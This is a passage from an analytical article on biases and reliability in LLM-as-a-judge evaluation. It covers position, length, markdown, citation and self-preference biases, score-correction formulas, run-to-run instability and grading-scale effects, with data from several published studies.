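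Long answers are often more complete, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this method for 12 kinds of bias in *Justice or Prejudice?*. For most of them, a language model edits one of the two answers or the judge's instructions. It might lengthen an answer or cite an invented book, but it must leave the answer as correct as before. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. To test for biases towards length and emotional tone, Ye and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers, 150 of them from MATH.

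Judges do not always give the same verdict on the same answer, so some verdicts would change even without an edit. A robustness rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret until someone has also run the judge twice on the unedited answers.

### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

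| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Favoured the first answer (%) | Favoured the second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the model's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

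The test is deliberately hard, because even a person could not always tell the two answers apart. When the answers came from different models, GPT-4 was more consistent if the models differed more in ability. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Position bias therefore does the most harm when a benchmark compares two similar models.

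It matters less for mathematics and code, where GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of the pairs, compared with 36% in the humanities.

Telling the judge to avoid position bias did not help much. The default prompt included that instruction, and a shorter prompt that omitted both this and the request for an explanation lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised it to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and did not noticeably improve agreement with human voters. The same examples made GPT-3.5 favour the second answer instead of the first.

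The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. If a judge always picks the first answer, each model then wins once and neither gains an advantage, but the pair gives no information about which answer is better.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. When the judges compared each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie, their accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11 points. GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Much of the drop comes from the scoring, because a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, whereas a judge that contradicts itself would be right about half the time if it saw only one order. Arena-Hard-Auto loses less information because it keeps both verdicts instead of converting conflicts into ties.

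Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible. On a scale where 1 means always favouring the first answer and 0 means no preference, none of the five judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above 0.04. However, the test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can recognise and call a tie, so it can miss a strong position bias. The judges of 2023 also called a tie every time when the answers were identical, yet one of them, Claude-v1, favoured the first of two similar answers in 75% of cases.

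Soumik's other results suggest that the order of the answers still matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged MT-Bench answers in both orders, 32.8% were ties. A longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on several criteria reduced the ties to 12.5%. Soumik attributes the drop to fewer conflicts between the two orders.

Judging answers in both orders also leaves random variation. Yorke used both orders when running GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard v2.0, and the verdict still changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts when the same judge ran again on the same answers. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

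### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour longer answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five points became a list of ten, with each point made twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

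GPT-4's result is reassuring only about crude padding, such as a list that repeats itself. Padding that reads like useful detail is harder to recognise. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was far higher when it was prompted for detailed answers than when it was prompted for concise ones.

Soumik tested the subtler kind of padding with 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. For example, a judge that chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the shorter in 20%, and neither in the rest would score +0.40.

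| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the judges preferred the longer answer. Claude leaned the other way, but with so few pairs its score is compatible with no preference at all. (One of the paper's summary claims is that every model disliked the expansions, which these figures contradict.)

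All five judges could recognise completeness. In 25 further pairs, Soumik set a complete answer against a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Gemini and Llama therefore seem to reward length whether or not it adds content, while Claude and GPT-4o reward it mainly when it does.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among judges in a much larger set of real answers. Researchers had already voted on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, and four open-weight models judged each pair in both orders. A regression then estimated how much each measured feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding the others constant.

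Length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic 70B, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, hardly did. The regression cannot control for everything that makes an answer good, so these associations do not prove that length changed the verdicts. But the human votes on the same pairs make it less likely that the longer answers were simply better.

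Hou and colleagues also instructed the judges to ignore length. Each of the four judges gave the same verdict as before on at least 97% of the pairs, so the instruction can't have removed a strong preference. Statistical corrections such as the length-control regression in AlpacaEval 2.0 are a more promising remedy because they don't depend on the judge following an instruction.

### Formatting and citations

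The largest and most consistent effect Soumik found was the judges' preference for markdown. Each answer appeared first in some comparisons and second in others, so the order of the answers cannot explain this preference.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and every other judge chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, but the largest could not.

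Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The longer prompt that made Claude more consistent raised its markdown score slightly, to 0.73, while also raising its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who checked only agreement with human votes would think the judge was much improved and miss that it still preferred markdown.

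A judge may also reward citations without checking them. In Hou and colleagues' study, only the human voters could open the sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. But people had a slight preference for fewer citations, and Skywork-Critic had a strong one.

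Citations do not always raise a judge's score. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) added references to a model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The model's score fell by almost half, whether the references were general or chosen to suit each question, and the judge often called them unnecessary. Unlike a researcher asking about the literature, most chatbot users do not expect a bibliography.

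### Factual errors compared with changes of style

The best-known comparison of style and substance comes from the same study. It also introduced SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues took a tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, made one kind of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost with each change.

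| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary, with few synonyms | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Tone made rude and sarcastic | 96% |

These are relative losses. If the model had started with a win rate of 40%, the factual errors would have lowered it to about 35%, compression to 15%, and sarcasm to less than 2%.

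Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are harsh on unconventional style and lenient on major factual errors. The results partly support this, but the alterations to the answers differ greatly in size. The researchers made each answer wrong by changing a single fact, while GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole answer to make it concise or sarcastic. One published example is a long plan for a chatbot that answers questions from data files. In the wrong version, one line recommends formatting the data inconsistently and the rest is as useful as before, while nearly every line of the sarcastic version mocks the user.

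The penalty for sarcasm also follows from the judge's instructions that the tone should normally be friendly. Most users would probably agree, so a judge that ignored the change in tone would be a poor guide to what people want from an assistant.

The penalty for compression is more surprising. It was almost five times the penalty for a factual error, even though the instructions called for answers without unnecessary detail and noted that short answers typically score higher on conciseness and correctness. Some of the penalty may be deserved, because the model that compressed the answers was instructed to keep their meaning but also to remove helpful tips and code comments, which some users would miss.

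Feuer and colleagues also instructed the judge not to write its own answer, whereas the standard Arena-Hard judge must write one before comparing the models' answers. Writing an answer first could help a judge detect false statements. When they removed this step in a separate test, the models' scores hardly changed, but they did not measure how many factual errors the judge detected.

The experiment shows that judges can penalize a factual error surprisingly little, but the 13% figure does not apply to errors in general. In a MATH problem, changing one fact might change the final answer, and answer matching would then give no credit. The most relevant version of the experiment for mathematics and code would use problems with known answers and compare the effect of a wrong final result with that of a change of style in an otherwise correct solution.

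In the extreme case, responses with no relevant content have obtained high scores or win rates on all three judge benchmarks.

### Separate marks for correctness and style

Feuer and colleagues gave another argument for their title. Before giving its overall verdict, the judge had to compare the two answers on each of five criteria. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

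| Criterion | Pearson correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

This would be strong evidence that style decides the verdict only if the five marks were independent, and they may not be. A judge that favors an answer may mark it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect when people do it. The style mark would then follow the verdict closely without having caused it.

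The study's own data suggest that the judge's marks for correctness and style overlap a great deal. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. This method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among several marks. The marks for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly, and about equally, on one hidden quantity, which they named "quality". Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness and style marks on individual answers. Correctness also varied somewhat on its own, so the judge did not treat the two as identical.

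The style marks did not fit the written definition of style very well either. The instructions described good style as varied and creative, without needless lists or generic introductions. Yet the tuned Llama model ranked above GPT-4 overall with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. The style ranking matched the overall ranking, so the judge must have given this model better marks for style too. These marks seem to reflect general approval more than the qualities in the definition.

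Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined the overlap directly in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, a follow-up study with the same lead author. Using four judges and the same five criteria, they found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. They also asked for each mark in a separate run, in case the overlap came from giving all the marks at once. This changed the marks considerably but not the order of the models.

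They then tried to predict each overall verdict from the five marks. The marks explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 48% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they explained 29% when the judge reasoned first and only about 10% when it did not. The unexplained variation may be random or may come from considerations not on the list.

After the Bradley-Terry calculation turned the verdicts into a score for each model, the marks explained almost 100% of the variation in those scores. Combining hundreds of verdicts hides inconsistencies in individual ones. This probably helps explain the correlation of 0.999 in the earlier study, which also compared overall scores for a small number of models.

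The low correlation for conciseness is easier to interpret because the judges scored it largely independently of the other criteria. They seem to have identified which answers were concise but given this almost no weight. The better models may also have written longer answers, which would lower the correlation even if the judges rewarded conciseness.

On the whole, the criterion marks cannot show that style outweighs correctness. The altered answers are better evidence, even though the alterations differed in size, because the researchers controlled what changed.

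### Telling the judge to put accuracy first

Yorke tried to reduce the influence of style on the mathematics and coding prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 by telling the judge that accuracy matters most. The new instructions told the judge to prefer the answer with more accurate technical claims, code, calculations and reasoning, even if the other answer was more helpful.

Under the new instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's score against o3-mini changed by only half a point, well within chance. The outcome changed on 26.9% of the prompts, compared with about 20% when the judge ran again with unchanged instructions. The new instructions therefore altered some verdicts, but about as much in one model's favour as in the other's.

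The small effect on the score has several possible explanations. The two models may have been about equally accurate, or the judge may already have given accuracy a lot of weight. The new prompt also dropped the requirement to write an answer before judging, which could have made errors harder to find, and an instruction to prefer the accurate answer helps only when the judge can identify it. Most of the prompts had no answer key, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

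### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Benchmarks normally hide the models' names, so any such preference has to come from the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing each judge's verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers could not say whether the bias existed, because they had little data and the differences were small. They added that a controlled experiment is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style is likely to change its quality.

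Problems with known answers let us separate a judge's deserved wins from its undeserved ones. Suppose a judge and a rival model attempt a set of problems, and only the judge is right on 70 while only the rival is right on 30. If the judge prefers its own answer on 81 of these 100 problems, that is 11 more than the 70 wins it deserved. The important figure is how often it prefers its own answer on the 30 problems it got wrong.

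Even a high figure there would not prove that the judge recognises and favours its own writing. It may instead be repeating the mistake it made when it solved the problem. Comparing it with another judge of similar ability on the same 30 pairs would help distinguish these explanations, since none of the answers would be the second judge's own.

In JudgeBench's results on mathematics and code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4o's answers more accurately than GPT-4o did, but its own answers less accurately than GPT-4o did. Claude was evidently worse at recognising its own mistakes than its general ability would suggest. A preference for its own style over another model's can't explain this, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

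CodeJudgeBench does not show the same pattern for programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both judged Gemini's code less accurately than Claude's, by about the same margin.

The reason a judge favors its own answers may not matter much for a ranking. A judge that overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes will give too much credit to its own wrong answers, and probably to those from related models that make the same mistakes. Hiding the style of the answers won't correct this, but giving the judge a correct reference answer should.

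More recent audits have not settled how strong self-preference is. Soumik compared answers by Gemini and Claude and found that judges did not consistently favour their own family. A second set of 100 pairs covered all five judges' families, but Soumik acknowledges that one answer in a pair may have been better than the other. Soumik also cites a 2026 study in which self-preference was not strongly related to a judge's ability, so stronger judges may still show it.

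A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Vicuna-7B may be an example. It scored 5.95 on MT-Bench after training on 3,000 conversations, almost the same as the 6.00 it reached with about 77 times as much text. Zheng and colleagues had selected the 3,000 from conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, which was also the judge. Some of the improvement over the base model was real, but GPT-4 may also have rewarded answers that resembled its own. Comparing GPT-4's scores with those from an unrelated judge would help separate the two effects.

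Yorke's data allow a rough comparison of this kind with newer models. GPT-4.1 judged its smaller relative, GPT-4.1 mini. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.0 points, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 favoured its relative. But replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.2 points. The baseline, o3-mini, is also an OpenAI model, so the comparison provides little evidence about a preference for the company's models in general.

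Self-preference does not always change a ranking. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so a preference for its own answers would lower every other model's win rate. If it lowered them all equally, the order would stay the same. The order changes when some evaluated models resemble the judge more than others, which is likely when developers train their models on the judge's output.

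## How judge errors and random variation change the order of models

A judge's mistakes change the order of models only if they help some models more than others. The size of the difference needed to change the order depends on whether the judge scores answers one at a time or compares them in pairs.

### Marking answers right or wrong

Suppose a judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Let q1 be the chance that it accepts a right answer and q0 the chance that it rejects a wrong one. As with a checking program, the expected score of a model that really solves a share p of the problems is:

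s = p × q1 + (1 − p) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in p gives:

s = (1 − q0) + p × (q1 + q0 − 1)

If the judge accepts right answers at the same rate, q1, and rejects wrong ones at the same rate, q0, for every model, a more accurate model has a higher expected score whenever q1 + q0 is greater than 1. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones reduces a 10-point gap in accuracy to a 6-point gap in expected score. If the judge guesses, q1 + q0 equals 1 and every model has the same expected score.

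In the next example, the error rates differ because model B's wrong answers are more convincing than model A's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted (q1) | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (1 − q0) | 20% | 60% |
| Judged score | 72.5% | 81% |

Model A gets 66.5 points from right answers and 6 from wrong ones, for a total of 72.5. Model B gets 57 points from right answers and 24 from wrong ones, for a total of 81. B ranks above A whenever the judge accepts more than about 39% of B's wrong answers.

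Judges that accept wrong answers affect the scores of very accurate models less, because these models give few wrong answers. A model that solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points this way, so the right answers that the judge rejects become more important. Style can have more influence on MT-Bench's marks out of ten, since two correct answers can get different marks.

### Correcting the score

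Solving the formula for p gives the true accuracy:

p = (s + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For model A, this is 0.525/0.75, or 70%. For model B, it is 0.21/0.35, or 60%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To estimate q1 and q0, an evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a sample of answers with both a judge's verdict and a trusted label.

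The correction can restore the right order only if the evaluator estimates the error rates separately for each model. Applying the same correction to every model widens the gaps between their scores but doesn't change their order. With a q0 of 0.6 for both models in the example, A's corrected accuracy would be 59% and B's 75%.

Lee and colleagues also advise reporting a confidence interval that covers two sources of uncertainty: the limited number of test answers and the limited number of calibration answers. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately:

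[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + p² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Suppose each model in the example has 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, of which 100 are right. B's raw score is 21 points too high, but its standard error is only 1.2 points. After correction, the standard error is 7.6 points for B and 3.2 for A. The corrected gap of 10 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8, so even 200 labelled answers per model would not establish that A is better.

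Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by choosing which answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, and then allocating the remaining labels to shorten the interval as much as possible. They also add one success and one failure to each calibration estimate, which makes the intervals more reliable when the calibration set is small.

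Researchers tested how correcting for judge errors affects rankings, using six models from 2023 and treating Chatbot Arena votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and tried to recover the models' order from the rest. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave exactly the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the small calibration set added more error than it removed. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, GPT-4.1's corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for its raw scores.

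An evaluator who has trusted labels could also drop the judge and calculate accuracy from the labels alone. Even with unlimited test answers, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise than the accuracy calculated from labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

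In mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can supply the labels cheaply, but it can also score the models directly, so the correction is most useful when only some prompts have a key or tests. It then assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the other prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption. One remedy they propose is to correct the scores for short and long answers separately and then combine them.

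### Comparing answers in pairs

A pairwise judge has to choose between two answers even when both are right. Suppose the better model solves 80% of the problems, the weaker one solves 70%, and their successes are independent.

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Both right | 56% |
| Both wrong | 6% |
| Only the better model right | 24% |
| Only the weaker model right | 14% |

Suppose only the better model is right on 24% of prompts, only the weaker model is right on 14%, and the judge picks the right answer 80% of the time in both cases. The better model then wins 80% of the 24% and 20% of the 14%, or 22% of all prompts. To reach an overall win rate of 50%, it needs another 28% from the remaining 62% of prompts, where both models are right or both are wrong. It therefore loses overall if it wins fewer than about 45% of those prompts, and a modest preference for the weaker model's style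 would be enough to cause that.

In general, let a and b be the two models' accuracies and c the chance that the judge picks the right answer when there is only one. Let R be the share of prompts on which both models are right or both are wrong, and t the share of those that the better model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The better model's win rate is:

1/2 + (c − 1/2) × (a − b) + (t − 1/2) × R

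In the example, the 10-point advantage in accuracy adds only three points to the win rate, compared with five under a perfect judge. The last term can be much larger, since R is 62%. In practice R is probably higher, because models tend to solve the same easy problems and fail on the same hard ones.

Style matters more as both models become accurate. R grows, and the difference in accuracy usually shrinks.

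| Accuracies | Prompts with only one right answer | Points that accuracy adds to the win rate | Share of other prompts that the better model must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 38% | 3.0 | 45.2% |
| 90% and 85% | 22% | 1.5 | 48.1% |
| 98% and 97% | 5% | 0.3 | 49.7% |

In the last row, almost any consistent preference for one model's presentation decides the ranking. That preference may be reasonable, because a user who gets two correct solutions would rather read the clearer one. But the resulting ranking is almost no evidence of which model solves more problems.

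These calculations assume that the judge is equally good at recognizing a correct answer whichever model wrote it. Stephan and colleagues found that judges did much worse when the weaker model was right, which would help the stronger model.

Yorke found three Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers both passed every available check. Two were programming problems, and the third was a trigonometric equation to which both models gave the same correct value. Each model won each of these prompts under at least one version of the judge tested in May 2026. On another programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the problem statement and o3-mini's passed them all, but the default judge clearly preferred the failing program. It reversed that verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August.

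### How precise a score is

The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the ones it could have contained, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Number of problems | Standard error at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 4.2 points | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
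| 5,000 (the MATH test set) | 0.7 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 70% on 140 problems is compatible with a true accuracy from about 62% to 78%.

Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because problems that both solve or both fail don't contribute to the gap. If d is the share of problems that only one of them solves, the standard error of the difference is √((d − (a − b)²)/n). For the models with accuracies of 80% and 70%, this is 5.1 points on 140 problems and 4.3 on 200. A 10-point gap therefore just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance on 140 problems and passes it on 200. If d were only 20%, the standard error on 140 problems would fall to 3.7 points and the gap would clearly pass the threshold.

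With samples of this size, chance alone could explain why answer matching and a judge rank two models differently when the models' scores are only a few points apart.

### Running the same judge again

A judge adds another source of variation because its verdicts on the same answers can change between runs, even at temperature zero. Likely causes include small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing.

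When Yorke reran the GPT-4.1 judge without changes, 21.2% of outcomes differed, but the overall score moved by only about one point. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three runs on the same day, on a scale where 50 means equal to o3-mini.

The scores stayed close because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, the results changed on 105 prompts, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's. But a change of about one point can alter a model's rank when other models have similar scores. When Yorke applied Arena-Hard's own scoring and added the published results of 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several models were within about two points of it.

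The unstable verdicts were mostly close calls. Verdicts changed 43% of the time on prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run, compared with about 5% of the time on those with the most decisive verdicts. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so the 21.2% figure is probably higher than it would be for an uneven pair.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) covered more models and judges. Four judges each assessed the same answers from ten models ten times, again at temperature zero. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts. The last column shows how many of the nine pairs of adjacent models in each judge's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence.

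| Judge | Verdicts changed, Arena-Hard | Verdicts changed, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Neighbours not separated, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 6 of 9 |

These rates are well below Yorke's. Ayyagari counted single verdicts, with the baseline's answer always first, whereas each of Yorke's outcomes combined two verdicts. The models also varied more in ability.

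Gemini's ranking was fairly stable, with the same top five models in every run. However, on AlpacaEval it reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick (39.6% raw win rate) and Llama 3.3 70B (39.3%) in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

Haiku's judgements were almost perfectly repeatable but still failed to separate seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. The main reason is the limited number of prompts. Averaging all ten of Gemini's runs, which removes most of the judge's own variation, still failed to separate six of its nine pairs on Arena-Hard. Adding prompts would therefore help more than running the judge more times.

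### Using a different judge

Replacing the judge can change the order of models much more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, the judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 13. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a problem of validity, because the score changes while the answers stay the same.

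In one of Ayyagari's comparisons, Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. All three Claude judges put Qwen first. This could be self-preference, but a length limit had cut off some of the longer answers, and the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently. The judges disagreed less on AlpacaEval, where every pair of judges agreed on the order of at least 93% of the model pairs.

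### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that a judge can give repeatable verdicts without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias of any judge tested. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right, its kappa was only 0.29.

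Yorke's results also show why repeatability alone is a poor goal. When the judge had to give a verdict without explaining it, and its instructions left out several other steps, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by four points. Most of the prompts had no known answer, so the results do not show which instructions made the judge more accurate.

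Norman and colleagues also argue that plain percentages exaggerate how well judges agree with people. On MT-Bench, their 21 judges agreed with human votes 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the reason they give, explains only part of the difference. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for three possible verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages exclude ties, while the kappa values apparently include them. A kappa of 0.5 would correspond to about 67% agreement, close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they included ties.

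Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often have more than one valid interpretation, so a single correct human label may not exist.

Comparing benchmarks is more useful for mathematics and code. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures how well a judge finds the right answer. MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human votes could easily pick one that is bad at finding the right answer.

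In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured judges' consistency without human labels. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. They checked whether each verdict stayed the same when the order was reversed, and counted how many verdicts would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking of the six answers.

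If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three models can agree with all of its preferences. On a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed baseline, the ranking then depends on which model is the baseline. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, even though the judge would prefer C in a direct comparison.

The best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Human judges were also an imperfect standard, since they were inconsistent on 33% of pairs in complex tasks. Asking a judge to write its own criteria for a question before comparing the answers reduced its order-related inconsistencies by 16%.

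Across 13 judges, consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.80 and 0.89 on two benchmarks with human labels. Low consistency is therefore a useful warning sign when no labels exist. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be consistent, so high consistency does not show that a judge's verdicts are right.

### The numbers on the grading scale

Even the numeric scale a judge uses can change a score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade its own answers on 13 scales, with the same criteria each time, and then converted all the marks to a range from 0 to 100.

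| Scale | MATH-500 | AIME | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 70.7 | 85.1 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 84.1 | 93.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 67.8 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 89.9 |

The biggest changes came from unusual scales that people are unlikely to use. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, over 80% of marks differed by more than ten points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. The judge may have given good answers a round 7, which converts to 80 rather than 100.

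The ordinary scales also gave different scores. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the Arena-Hard score by about four points but hardly changed the MATH-500 score. On average, 11.8% of marks moved by more than ten points on four benchmarks with checkable answers, compared with 19.9% on four that need more judgment. However, marks moved more often on AIME, which has checkable answers, than on Arena-Hard.

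A change of scale that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change their order. But comparing scores from separate evaluations can be misleading, because a four-point lead on Arena-Hard could come entirely from one team grading out of five and the other out of ten.

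## How far the two kinds of ranking disagree in practice

Saad-Falcon, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2024) produced one of the fuller comparisons while building Archon, a program that combines several language models into one system, described in *An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques*. To choose the models, they scored each one alone on the three judge benchmarks and on MATH and CodeContests. Ten of the twelve models have scores on all five. In the table, the judge scores are win rates and the MATH and CodeContests scores are pass@1, all in percent.

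| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 | 82.0 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.1 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 79.5 | 9.3 |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 45.6 | 44.7 | 53.8 | 76.0 | 7.1 |
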